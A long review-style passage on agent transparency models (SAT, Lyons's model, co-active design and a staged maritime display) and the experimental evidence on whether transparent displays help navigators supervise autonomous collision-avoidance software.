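*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes the SAT model, which they developed at the US Army Research Laboratory for people who work with military robots and drones. The paper uses "agent" to mean a robot or program that acts with some independence. Chen and colleagues wanted operators to accept an agent's good suggestions and override its bad ones, so they expected a transparent display to lower people's trust in an agent that is often wrong.

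The model sorts what the operator sees into three levels:

- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and intends to do: its current state, goals, plans and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers why, meaning its reasoning and the constraints and opportunities it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the predicted consequences, the chance of success and any uncertainty in the predictions.

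These follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting), except that Chen and colleagues treated theirs as separate aspects that a designer can combine as needed, while Endsley's build on each other. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome (levels 1 and 3). In the head-on encounter described earlier, these would be the 12-degree turn and the CPA of 0.83 miles that it should produce.

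One of their examples is a planner that assigns tasks to several unmanned vehicles. At level 1, the operator sees the planned routes, the vehicles' fuel, sensor feeds, weather reports and known threats. At level 2, the size of each icon could show how soon that vehicle can reach the target, and a faded icon could show that the vehicle lacks the right equipment. The operator can then see why the planner did not choose the nearest vehicle. Level 3 adds the time the plan should take, its chance of success and its limitations, such as a dependence on old weather data.

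In this original version, information flows only from the agent to the operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extends it into the two-way Dynamic SAT model, in which people and agents both share their goals, reasoning and predictions, and each can see who is responsible for what. The three levels also affect one another. A new prediction can lead the agent to change its plan, which changes its reasons and later predictions.

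For example, a ship's supervisor might hear over the radio that a crossing vessel is about to stop for a harbour pilot. A one-way display would show the supervisor that the software predicts the vessel will keep going, but only a two-way display would let the supervisor enter the correction and have the software plan again. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues noted that the extended model is most relevant to agents that can learn from human input or at least understand it. It would add little to a ship's planner that accepts only a new course and speed.

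### Lyons's model and co-active design

Lyons worked for a US Air Force research office and was concerned with how people come to trust robots appropriately. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) divides the information a robot should give people into two groups. The first covers the robot and its view of the world: its purpose, its current task and progress, the principles behind its analysis, and the conditions around it. The second covers what the robot understands about the people it works with, including how they share the work and whether someone is tired, stressed or overloaded.

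The second group has no counterpart in the ship display. If a supervisor of three ships has not responded to anything for ten minutes, the software might usefully show that it has detected this and no longer assumes that someone is watching. Lyons also pointed out that some transparency can come from training. A supervisor could learn before a watch how the planner weighs collision risk against delay, instead of reading about it in every encounter. Lyons used the four stages from 2000, but for their original purpose of describing how a person and a machine divide the work.

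Johnson's group wanted designers to start from how people and machines depend on each other, and proposed three criteria for supporting that dependence, which are defined in *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014). Observability means each party makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge visible to the other. Predictability means each acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning. Directability means each can influence what the other does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

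They did not want designers to maximise any of the three, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. They also avoided linking observability to particular steps inside the machine, since a person might need to observe any of them.

By these criteria, the ship display is incomplete even with every layer switched on. It makes the software observable and fairly predictable, but a supervisor who thinks a 12-degree turn is too small also needs a way to ask for 30 degrees.

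### One ship display in both schemes

The table sorts the contents of the head-on encounter display by stage and by SAT level. The last column extends Chen and colleagues' military examples, since they did not classify a ship's display. The final two rows list information that the sample display leaves out but a supervisor could well want.

| Item | Maritime stage | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Green circles around detected vessels; sensor status | Condition detection | 1, current state |
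| Vessel type, such as "MV" | Condition detection or analysis | 1, current state |
| "HO" for head-on; oncoming vessel in red | Condition analysis | 2, reasoning |
| Room to manoeuvre; factors behind the safe speed | Condition analysis | 2, constraints |
| CPA of 0.2 miles if neither ship turns | Condition analysis | 2 as a reason to turn, 3 as a prediction |
| Planned track; "GW"; next action | Action planning | 1, plans and proposed actions |
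| Current action | Action control, shown with the plan | 1, current state |
| CPA of 0.83 miles after the turn | Action planning | 3, predicted outcome |
| Margin of error in that CPA | All stages | 3, uncertainty |

The two schemes agree most at SAT's level 2, where most results of the analysis stage also count as reasons. They differ most at level 1, which combines information from the first stage and the last two. For example, level 1 includes both a detected vessel and a planned turn, because both belong to the basic picture that an operator needs. SAT groups information by what the operator needs to know rather than by the processing stage that produces it.

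This affects whether the supervisor could notice the undetected fishing boat from the earlier example. Van de Merwe and colleagues begin with the plan and add the detected vessels last. A designer who began with everything in SAT's level 1 might show both at once, and the supervisor could then notice that the boat had no circle. But SAT's general definition of level 1 mentions only the agent's own state, goals and plans, and the planner example adds sensor feeds and threats. A designer who followed the definition closely could leave the circles out.

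### Where predictions and uncertainty belong

SAT has a separate level for predictions and uncertainty, while the staged model spreads them across the stages. Suppose the software's estimate of the oncoming ship's heading is accurate only to within two degrees. It plans a 12-degree turn assuming the other ship is heading 180 degrees, which gives a CPA of 0.83 miles. The CPA will be about 0.93 miles if the ship is actually heading 182 degrees, but only 0.72 miles if it is heading 178, which is below the system's minimum of 0.8.

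The uncertainty enters at detection, spreads to the predicted track during analysis, and determines in planning whether the turn is large enough. A designer working through the stages might put "heading accurate to two degrees" in the sensor table and leave it at that. The supervisor would then have to work out that the turn might be too small. Level 3 of SAT leads the designer to the more useful statement that the ships will pass between 0.7 and 0.9 miles apart.

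Chen and colleagues reviewed research on how to display such uncertainty and found that the question was far from settled. They tentatively favoured ranges over numerical probabilities, and graphics over numbers. On a ship's display, the designer might show the other vessel's predicted track inside a band that widens with time.

The stages help when the supervisor sees that the range is too wide and wants to narrow it. If the doubt comes from a poor radar track, waiting for a few more sweeps may resolve it. If the doubt is about whether the other ship will turn, a radio call would be better than waiting. A single range for the CPA doesn't distinguish these cases, so a good display would show the range with the plan and let the supervisor trace the range to its source.

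### Finding the fault

The best reason to organise a display by stage is that it helps operators trace a problem to its source. Suppose a trawler with its nets out is approaching from the ship's port side. The software labels it a motor vessel and holds the ship's course and speed, but the COLREGs require a power-driven ship to keep clear of a trawler that is fishing.

The supervisor can trace the mistake through the layers. The trawler has a green circle, so the software has detected it, but the label "MV" (motor vessel) is wrong. Standing on would be correct for a motor vessel, so the planner worked correctly given the information it received. The supervisor now knows that the ship must give way, that its classifications need checking for the rest of the watch, and which component the engineers should examine. If the label had been right and the ship had still stood on, the supervisor would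 have had reason to distrust the planner instead.

A display organised by SAT could include the same label, and a careful supervisor would find the same mistake. But a missed boat, a wrong label and a badly chosen turn could all appear at level 1, so the supervisor would learn little from the level about which component had failed. Stages have this advantage only if the software has separate components for detection, analysis and planning, and some collision-avoidance software does not.

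### Is a familiar way of working easier to judge?

Van de Merwe and colleagues also chose the stages because of the research on compatibility mentioned earlier. That research concerns strategic conformance, which is how well a machine's way of solving a problem matches a person's.

In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013), 16 professional air traffic controllers worked in simulations with software that suggested ways to keep aircraft apart. They accepted suggestions more often, agreed with them more and responded faster when the suggestions fitted their own strategies.

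Later results were less clear. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) investigated why controllers had sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions when they mistakenly believed the solutions came from software. Familiarity with a solution was evidently not enough to make them accept it. In *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), nine trainee controllers accepted suggestions that matched their own strategies more often than other suggestions. The difference was about as large as in earlier studies but was not statistically significant. With so few participants, this result neither confirms the effect nor rules it out.

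We could infer little about the ship display even from a strong effect. The controllers were responding to whether a solution resembled their own, whereas the four stages affect only how the display arranges the information. A display could present detection, analysis and planning in order and still end with a manoeuvre that no navigator would choose.

Acceptance is also the wrong measure for a supervisor, who has to reject bad plans as well as accept good ones. The software is most useful when it finds a good manoeuvre that the supervisor would have missed, and it will not match the supervisor's own strategy. A match may be dangerous when the supervisor and the software are both wrong, for example when both favour a starboard turn because neither has noticed the fishing boat. Strategic conformance is therefore a reason to test the staged display, but weak evidence that it works.

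### What the supervisor wants to ask

The main objection to the staged model is that a display can show the software's steps accurately and still leave out what the supervisor needs. A supervisor watching the head-on encounter may mostly want to know whether to step in and how long they can wait before deciding.

The second part has a numerical answer. Suppose the ship has not yet turned, and the supervisor is prepared to order a turn of up to 40 degrees. If the ship continues north for *t* hours, the other vessel will be 6 − 24*t* miles ahead and still 0.2 miles to port. Turning 40 degrees at that point changes the other vessel's relative velocity to about (−7.71, −21.19) knots, so:

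CPA ≈ (0.2 × 21.19 + 7.71 × (6 − 24*t*)) / 22.55

Setting the CPA to the minimum of 0.8 miles gives a *t* of about 0.175 hours, or ten and a half minutes. After that, even a 40-degree turn would not keep the ships at least 0.8 miles apart. A real ship would have to start turning earlier because the turn takes time.

The most useful thing the display could show may be how much time the supervisor has left to step in, such as "ten minutes", but no processing stage has to produce that figure. The software can detect, analyse, plan and steer without calculating it. SAT's level 3 comes closer, but it covers the predicted outcome of the agent's own plan, not what the supervisor could still do instead. Co-active design would lead to the figure most directly, because a designer who examined how the ship depends on its supervisor would have to ask when help would come too late.

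Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that showing people everything a machine does and why makes no sense if the automation is also supposed to save them mental work. He thinks that what a machine communicates should depend on what the person delegated to it. For example, a supervisor might instruct a ship to pass at least 0.8 miles from other traffic and stay south of a certain buoy. The display could then briefly confirm that the plan meets both conditions, and give details only when it cannot confirm this. This would suit someone with several ships to watch, but the confirmation would be false if the software had missed a vessel.

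These objections apply less to the staged ship display than they first appear to. Van de Merwe's group drew its list of information from goal-directed task analysis, a method that Endsley and others developed for situation awareness, and used the stages only to divide the list. The group also took its account of what transparency should reveal (intent, performance, future plans and reasoning) from Chen and colleagues.

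But the division can still affect what a display leaves out. The sample display shows the CPA that made the turn necessary, but not the CPA that the turn should achieve. A designer could catch such gaps by arranging the detailed layers by stage and then checking each against SAT's three levels, to see whether a supervisor can find out what the ship is doing, why, and with what expected result. Madsen and colleagues, including van de Merwe, combined the two ideas in a similar way when they assessed layers for a ship display by the level of situation awareness each supported. Navigators preferred the layers that helped with projection, which is another reason to show predicted outcomes clearly.

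### Do people sort the information consistently?

Wide use of SAT has exposed a practical weakness. *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) examined five experiments based on various models. Van de Merwe and colleagues summarise the review as finding that studies using SAT differed in which information they assigned to which level, and that this may have contributed to their differing results.

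The projects that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe show how this happens. One experiment with a vehicle planner included uncertainty in level 3, but a follow-up added it as a separate condition after all three levels. A third experiment, with a robot that carries supplies for soldiers, also had a separate uncertainty condition. Its display marked uncertainty about what the robot had detected in its current surroundings, whereas the original level 3 covered uncertainty about predictions.

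Researchers have also placed the age of information at different levels. In 2014, Chen and colleagues treated an old weather report as a limitation, to be shown at level 3. In a later experiment, software recommended new routes for a convoy and gave reasons such as dense fog ahead. One version added that the fog report was an hour old, and the researchers counted this as extra information about reasoning, which is level 2. In *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, Daronnat and colleagues (2022) describe the levels as a way to assess users' understanding, although Chen and colleagues had defined them as kinds of information for an agent to provide.

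Processing stages are also applied inconsistently. Two groups working with the same DNV scheme had already put a vessel's type under different stages, and safe speed and predicted tracks were just as hard to place. The four stages may look more consistent than SAT mainly because fewer teams have used them to build displays.

Processing stages offer a better way to settle some disagreements. If two designers disagree about where a vessel's type belongs, they can check which software component produces it. With situation awareness, they might disagree about whether a CPA of 0.2 miles is a reason or a prediction, and they would have no component to check because it is both, depending on what the supervisor uses it for. But checking the software doesn't work when one component does several jobs, such as a planner that calculates collision risk while it compares manoeuvres. It may also give different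 answers for two ships whose displays look identical.

Researchers could avoid much of this confusion under either scheme by publishing a list of every item in each version of a display. A later team could then see whether an improvement came from adding the CPA, the vessel types or the planned track, whatever level or stage the first team assigned them to.

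## Do the layers help people supervise?

In the one direct test of the ship layers, navigators understood the software better when the display showed more of its reasoning, but they took longer to do so. A supervisor also has to notice when a plan is bad and step in before it is too late, and researchers have hardly tested whether the layers help with that. Experiments in other fields give some idea of what to expect, but their results conflict.

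### Seventeen experiments from other fields

For their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments that compared more transparent with less transparent automation in safety-critical work. The search returned 1,714 papers published between 2000 and the start of 2021. They read 59 in full and kept 17. Nine of the 17 concerned military work, typically with drones or with a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Cars, civil defence and civil aviation accounted for two each, and nuclear power and robotics for one each.

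In six studies, participants judged the automation's proposals, for example by choosing between two plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. In five, they supervised the automation, watching what it did and taking over when necessary. In the other six, they monitored it without having to intervene. The table gives the results for each kind of task.

| Task | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
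|---|---|---|---|
| Judging proposals (6 studies) | Measured in one study, with a mixed result | No change where measured | Better decisions in three studies, no difference in one; responses faster in two, slower in one, unchanged in one |
| Supervising (5 studies) | Better or unchanged | Lower in three studies, higher in one | Mostly better, but worse in one nuclear experiment |
| Only monitoring (6 studies) | Better at levels 2 and 3 in one study, otherwise little or no effect | Mixed | Hardly measured |

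A ship's supervisor may do all of these tasks in a single watch. If the software asks for approval before it turns, the supervisor is judging a proposal. If it turns unless somebody stops it, the supervisor is doing what the review calls supervising. In open water with no other vessel nearby, the supervisor only monitors, perhaps for hours. There is the least evidence about monitoring, which may take up most of the watch.

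The results for judging proposals are the most encouraging. In three studies, participants with a more transparent display accepted more of the good proposals and rejected more of the bad ones. They had become better at telling the two apart, not just more trusting, since more trust alone would have led them to accept more proposals of both kinds.

One of the few studies with professionals, however, found that airline pilots did less to verify a computer's plans when the display was more transparent. The pilots acted as ground staff and checked suggestions for where to land aircraft that could not reach their destination. They may have found the information they needed in the display, so that further checking would have wasted time, or they may have found the explanation convincing enough to stop looking. The number of checks cannot distinguish between the two. The second possibility would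 be dangerous on a ship if the software had missed a fishing boat, because its explanation for a turn would still make sense.

Twelve of the 17 studies used non-experts, typically university students or local residents who took part for money or course credit. Another study did not describe its participants. Only four used people with relevant experience, and two of those studied ordinary car drivers, so the airline pilots and nuclear operators were the only trained professionals. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176 people. Many studies reported too few statistics for van de Merwe and colleagues to combine effect sizes, so the review shows how often transparency helped but not by how much.

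The studies also measured awareness in different ways. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers pause a simulation, hide the displays and ask factual questions, such as where the nearest vehicle is. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate their own awareness. One study of helicopter crews working with drones used both and found an improvement with SAGAT but not SART. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggested that SART may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. This matters for supervision because someone who is confident in a wrong picture of the traffic is less likely to look again.

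Workload rose in only two studies. In one, the evidence was that people's eyes rested on the displays for longer. In the other, participants rated physical demand higher, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. However, transparency seldom reduced workload.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, were less impressed by the experiments based on the SAT model. They found the strongest evidence for improvements in task performance and trust, but even that was inconsistent. There were few results for awareness, and the effects were weak. They also thought the experiments should have included a baseline condition.

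The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of automation with no transparency. The aircraft had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Skraaning and colleagues recount that the cockpit gave pilots no way to tell what this software was doing, and that their operations manual did not mention it. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor activated the software and the pilots fought a system they could not understand. Transparency may help most by telling people that the automation is acting at all, and an experiment that compares a fairly informative display with a very informative one would not measure this benefit.

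In all 17 studies, each display kept everything from the one before and added more, which makes it hard to tell which addition helped. If people perform best when a display shows the plan, the reasons and the predicted outcome, the prediction might have worked just as well without the reasons. The ship layers are cumulative in the same way.

### Small devices and whole plants

The nuclear study in the review, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), contains three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope plant simulator. Their results differ in a way that matters for ships. In the first two experiments, the automation controlled individual parts of the plant. It included controllers that regulate a process and interlocks that block unsafe actions, such as starting a pump while a valve is shut.

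The transparent displays showed what each automatic device was doing next to the equipment it controlled. Operators could also open detailed displays for controllers and programs, and received visual and spoken messages about the automation's activities. With this information, they judged their tasks less complex, responded faster to disturbances and detected more deviations in the plant. They also achieved more of their goals, such as completing all the steps of a start-up.

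Awareness improved only in the second experiment, and only when the spoken messages included the cause of an equipment failure as well as the failure itself. It was measured with SART, a self-rating scale, so the operators may only have felt better informed. The faster responses and better detection are stronger evidence because they do not depend on self-ratings.

In the third experiment, the 2009 study, automation started the plant from cold while operators watched for problems. Two additional displays showed which part of the sequence the software was carrying out, what it had done, what it would do next, and any alerts. Operators without these displays had to infer all this from the plant's measurements. The displays made no difference to awareness, workload or success in reaching goals. Operators who had them detected fewer deviations and did less to verify the state of the plant.

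Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that developers should be cautious about assuming that transparency helps with software that acts like an independent agent. In a later report with Joe, they cite the 2009 experiment as demonstrating that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

But in the third experiment, the software had taken over a much larger job than in the others, and the information about it was on separate displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggested that operators may not have had the capacity to monitor both the plant and the software, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Because both things changed at once, the experiments cannot show which was responsible.

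A ship's collision-avoidance system is like the system in the third experiment, because it carries out a whole manoeuvre with several steps and the supervisor has to keep track of both the traffic and the software. The ship display is more like those in the first two experiments, because most of the layers mark vessels on a radar picture that the supervisor would be watching anyway. If separate displays caused the problem, the ship layers should mostly avoid it, apart from the tables beside the radar picture. Better placement would help only a little if the problem is supervising such capable software.

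*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a small ship study, supports the idea that the placement of information matters. Five participants supervised a vessel whose software could warn them of an unusual hazard. The warning and an AI-written explanation appeared on an upper screen, while a map of the vessel's past and predicted path appeared on a lower one. Participants said this split their attention, and asked for the path to be shown on the camera picture so that they could switch between screens less. They said they were more confident in the system when information was up to date and already where they were looking. The study used no rating scales or scores, so it is better evidence that the design problem exists than of how much it affects performance.

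### Seventy encounters for testing the ship layers

None of these studies tested the layers that van de Merwe's group had designed. To test them, the group first needed realistic traffic situations, varied enough that participants would not start to recognise them. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that a navy-certified navigator with five years of experience built 70 situations in a desktop simulator. There were 22 head-on encounters, 24 crossings and 24 cases of overtaking.

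In 12 of the 70 cases, the ships were not on a collision course. Without such cases, someone could report a collision risk every time and always be right. Another 12 included a vessel that could not manoeuvre freely, for instance because it was taking on fuel, and 12 took place near land. In eight, the supervised ship was the stand-on vessel.

Half of the situations were low in complexity and half were high. Complexity here means how much room the ship has to manoeuvre, not simply the number of vessels. In a low-complexity encounter, the ship could turn in any direction to avoid a collision. In a high-complexity one, something ruled out certain manoeuvres. For example, a buoy was in the way in a crossing, or the ship was hemmed in on both sides in an overtaking encounter.

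A third example does not quite fit the definition, because the obstacles restrict the crossing vessel that should give way, while the ship itself has to stand on. The supervisor then has to consider whether the other vessel can give way as the rules require, which is a different problem from finding room for one's own ship.

Two navigators who had not built the situations checked them in a day-and-a-half workshop. For each one, they said whether there was a risk of collision, what kind of encounter it was and whether the ship should give way or stand on. They also rated its realism, complexity and likelihood on seven-point scales. The team discussed any mismatch between the navigators' answers and the intended situation, then revised the set. This made participants less likely to misunderstand an encounter simply because it was ambiguous.

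The team also simplified the situations to keep the experiment controlled. The supervised ship was never on a collision course with more than one vessel, and never had to give way to one vessel while standing on for another. Yet the deck-officer students described earlier had misread a proposed route in encounters with two vessels. The team left out grounding, weather and technical failures. The results therefore apply most directly to fairly clear encounters in which the software and its sensors are working.

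### What 34 navigators understood

In the experiment, van de Merwe and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of an autonomous collision-avoidance system. They used 16 traffic situations at the two levels of complexity, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. This would allow two situations for each of the eight combinations of complexity and transparency.

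This experiment differs from most of the earlier ones in having 34 qualified participants. The researchers measured awareness, workload and the time people took to understand the system's decisions and planned actions.

More transparency improved situation awareness without increasing workload. In complex traffic, awareness fell, workload rose and navigators took longer to understand the display, whatever the level of transparency. The one exception was level 2 awareness (here, understanding the system's reasoning), for which transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity.

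Suppose, using invented figures, that navigators with a minimal display correctly answer 80 per cent of questions about the system's reasoning in simple traffic and 60 per cent in complex traffic. If a more transparent display raises both figures to about 85 per cent, complexity no longer affects their accuracy. The finding is more interesting than a small improvement everywhere because the layers helped most in complex traffic, where navigators would otherwise have understood the least.

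The analysis layer is a plausible explanation. In open water, a navigator can usually guess why a ship is turning to starboard in a head-on encounter. If a buoy blocks that turn and the ship slows down instead, the manoeuvre is harder to explain from the traffic alone. The display would help explain it by showing where the ship has room to manoeuvre.

This result is somewhat circular, however, because people who can see the system's reasoning on the screen should find it easier to describe. It is still useful, since the extra information could easily have confused people and evidently did not. But understanding the software's reasoning is different from judging whether it is right. In the fishing boat example, a supervisor could explain perfectly why the software had chosen a 12-degree turn and still fail to prevent the collision.

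But navigators also needed more time when the display showed the system's reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advised developers to be careful about using transparency in time-critical applications.

How much extra reading time matters depends on when the supervisor starts reading. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each get about 120 metres closer every ten seconds. Ten more seconds of reading are trivial when the ships are 15 minutes from meeting, but they use up a sixth of the available time if the software alerts the supervisor only 60 seconds before the ship has to turn.

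The extra time may also help explain why workload stayed the same, since people who can take longer over a fuller display do not have to work harder. If they had to answer within a fixed time, they might feel more strained, or read less of the display and lose the gain in understanding. An experiment could test whether the layers still help under a deadline.

Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, summarises the experiment as finding effects on awareness and task performance, but not on workload. The performance effect that van de Merwe and colleagues report is a longer time to understand the system, not an improvement.

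The experiment supports showing more of the system's reasoning. It does not show whether grouping that reasoning by stage works better than other groupings, because it did not compare them.

### Seeing ahead and holding back

In the other main ship experiment, published in 2025, Madsen and colleagues, including van de Merwe, divided the information differently. Their layers used labels, diagrams and simulations to present different aspects of an operation. They tested the layers in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators, measuring awareness with SAGAT and asking participants how satisfied they were with the layers.

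The participants preferred layers that improved level 3 awareness (projection). This fits the earlier study, in which all seven students asked to fast-forward an encounter. A navigator looking at a planned turn mainly wants to know where every ship will be afterwards.

The layers did not improve awareness evenly across the three levels, possibly because people's attention is limited. Someone studying a simulation of the next ten minutes is not looking for small echoes nearby at that moment. A layer that helps people look ahead could therefore leave them slightly less aware of what is present now, and a single overall awareness score would hide this trade-off.

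Participants also tended to be passive in their decisions. *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Madsen, 2024), a slide presentation on this line of research, lists better performance with the layers and improved level 3 awareness among the main findings. The same slide also lists "Refrain from intervention when necessary". This is ambiguous, but given the passive decisions reported in the article, it probably means that people held back when they should have stepped in.

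If that reading is correct, this is the most worrying result in the ship research. A supervisor may foresee that the ship will pass uncomfortably close to another vessel and still leave the software alone, perhaps assuming that there is a good reason for the close pass. Better awareness would then fail to improve supervision, because it is supposed to help by leading people to act on the problems they foresee. A clear picture of the plan could even encourage supervisors not to intervene, because a plan drawn out in detail looks as if someone has checked it.

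The passive tendency may not come from the layers. People may defer to software regardless of what it shows them, especially in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. To find out whether the layers cause the passivity, researchers would have to compare how often people intervene with and without them in encounters where intervention is clearly right.

### When transparency made things worse

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite of the result with the 34 navigators. They tested 24 US Army aviators on a computer task with four jobs to do at once. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over part of the work. A transparent display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, while an opaque one did not. The handover was voluntary in some sessions and forced by the software in others. Each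 aviator completed all four combinations of display and handover.

The transparent display increased workload and made the aviators less efficient at handling several tasks. They were also better at understanding the situation and projecting what would happen next when they used the opaque display. Eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how much of the variation in a measure is associated with a given factor, was 0.35 for workload and 0.29 for awareness. Researchers conventionally call anything above about 0.14 large. A statistical classifier using only the workload measures could identify which display an aviator had been using about 97 per cent of the time.

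Transparency may have helped the navigators and hindered the aviators because their tasks differed. Both groups were professionals, so expertise is not an obvious explanation. The aviators had plenty of other work, and every glance at the automation's explanation took time from it. The navigators' task was to understand the system, so reading the display was their work. A supervisor with one ship in light traffic is closer to the navigators, while one with several ships and a radio to answer is closer to the aviators.

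The displays also explained different things. The aviators learned why the software had taken over part of their work, but little about the jobs they still had to do. The ship layers show which vessel is on a collision course and where the ship has room to turn, which a supervisor needs to know anyway. Information about automation probably takes the least extra attention when it also describes the situation. The Army experiment is therefore stronger evidence against adding explanations to a busy screen than against marking vessels on a radar picture.

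Vogl and colleagues' results on handovers may matter just as much for ships. Voluntary handovers preserved the aviators' understanding of the situation, with an effect size (eta squared) of 0.58, about twice that of the display. They also helped aviators match their reliance to the automation, whereas transparency alone did not significantly increase trust. Overall, results were best with an opaque display and voluntary handovers, and worst with a transparent display and forced handovers. If this holds at sea, a supervisor who can choose when to take over may cope better than one who is suddenly given control, even with a full explanation.

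The four-officer study by Jose and colleagues also found that explanations helped people understand the system but could add to their workload. Workload did not change for the 34 navigators, but these results make it unsafe to assume the same for every display and every watch.

### Would a supervisor catch a bad plan?

Most of the ship studies could not show whether the layers help people supervise, because they gave participants few problems to catch. Van de Merwe and colleagues built traffic situations without technical failures, and they asked the 34 navigators to interpret the system, not to take over from it.

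A larger survey has the same limit. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, showed pictures of two developing encounters to 66 people with maritime backgrounds, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents first said what they would do, then saw the pictures again with an AI assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had contributed to it. Respondents found the assistant easy to understand, but most disagreed that seeing it had changed what they intended to do.

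The survey cannot show whether this reflects healthy independence or a useless assistant. The assistant's advice was always correct and mostly matched the respondents' own decisions, so they seldom had a reason to change them. Their trust was also almost identical after the simple and complicated encounters. In written comments, some worried that officers would stop thinking for themselves or that faulty sensors would mislead the assistant, but the survey did not test either concern.

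In *Foundation models on the bridge*, all five participants took over safely when needed and avoided a collision. They all noticed the hazard to some extent, but the software had displayed a warning about it. The study therefore shows that people can respond to a warning, but a supervisor's harder job is to notice a problem that the software has not detected.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe actions by human operators were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when someone has to build up awareness quickly and then act. At best, a comprehension test taken in calm conditions measures only how well operators build up that awareness.

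A better test would include both good and bad plans and record how often people reject each kind. Suppose that supervisors who see only the plan reject 50 per cent of the bad plans and 10 per cent of the good ones, while those who see all the layers reject 70 per cent of the bad plans and 25 per cent of the good ones. Supervisors catch more mistakes with the layers, but this might only be because the layers make them more suspicious of every plan.

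Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ (d-prime), which compares the rates after converting each to a position on the standard normal curve:

d′ = z(share of bad plans rejected) − z(share of good plans rejected)

With only the plan, d′ = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. With all the layers, d′ = 0.52 − (−0.67), or about 1.20. In this invented case, supervisors who see all the layers are slightly worse at telling good plans from bad, although they stop more of the bad ones. That might still be worthwhile if rejecting a good plan takes only a few minutes, but not if each rejection meant that a tired supervisor had to steer the ship by hand through heavy traffic.

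The test would also have to record when people stepped in. In the head-on example, where the other vessel starts six miles ahead and 0.2 miles to port, a supervisor willing to turn 40 degrees to starboard has about ten and a half minutes to start the turn if the ships are to pass at least 0.8 miles apart. Somebody who correctly rejects the plan after 12 minutes is too late to keep that distance. Measuring the CPA each supervisor achieves would reflect both the quality of the decision and its timing, and would show whether the extra reading time does any harm.

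The rarity of real failures is harder to reproduce. If software mishandles one encounter in 20,000, then 34 navigators who each see 16 encounters would together have less than a 3 per cent chance of meeting a failure. Researchers therefore have to plant mistakes, but if they plant many, participants learn to expect them and stay more alert than a real supervisor who has not seen a failure for months.

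Researchers could instead give each participant a long, uneventful watch with a single mistake near the end. This would be much closer to the job, but each person would provide only one useful observation. Suppose 17 navigators had the full layers and 17 had only the plan. If 12 in the first group and eight in the second caught the mistake, the difference could easily be due to chance. A convincing answer would require far more navigators and many hours of mostly uneventful simulator time.

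## How can the display explain why one manoeuvre was chosen?

A planned track shows what the software will do, but not why it rejected the other options. In the head-on encounter, a supervisor who would have slowed down or turned slightly to port sees a line bending to starboard and can only guess whether the software evaluated either alternative. The analysis layer shows how the software interprets the traffic, but several manoeuvres may suit the same traffic. Jose and colleagues tried to explain the choice with contrastive explanations, which compare the chosen manoeuvre with a particular alternative and give a reason for preferring it. In van de Merwe's adapted stages, these explanations belong to action planning.

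### Transparency and explainability

Van de Merwe's group counts the reasons behind a plan as part of transparency. Endsley uses the word more narrowly in *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023). For her, transparency concerns what a system is doing now and will do next, and it supports situation awareness. Explainability mostly concerns the reasons for the system's past actions, and it helps people build a mental model, or general understanding, of how the system works.

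The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which deals largely with military operations, makes the same distinction. It concludes that because busy people can rarely absorb a long explanation, they will rely mainly on the live display in fast-moving situations, and explanations will mostly help them understand the system better in future. For example, a supervisor might learn after a watch that the planner penalises port turns heavily, and be less surprised the next time it turns to starboard.

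Explanations can also help with the decision at hand if there is time to study a recommendation first. Jose and colleagues designed a program for this case. It simulates the encounter ahead in five-second steps until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed, then explains that decision so that the supervisor can read the reason before the manoeuvre begins. However, the explanation depends on a forecast. If the other ship turns in the meantime, the planner may choose a different manoeuvre from the one explained.

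### Fact and foil

A complete answer to "Why did the ship turn to starboard?" would have to cover the other ship's course, the rules, the minimum passing distance and everything else that affected the choice. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, describes questions about why one thing happened rather than another. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the fact and the one that did not happen the foil. He argued that such questions are generally easier to answer, because the answer only has to cover the difference between the fact and the foil.

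The right explanation depends on the foil, the alternative with which the chosen action is compared. In the review's example, saying that Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot explains why she did not leave it closed, but not why she did not turn on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do either. Similarly, "to avoid the oncoming ship" explains why a ship did not hold its course, but not why it turned to starboard rather than port. If a display uses a different foil from the one the supervisor has in mind, its explanation can be true but unhelpful.

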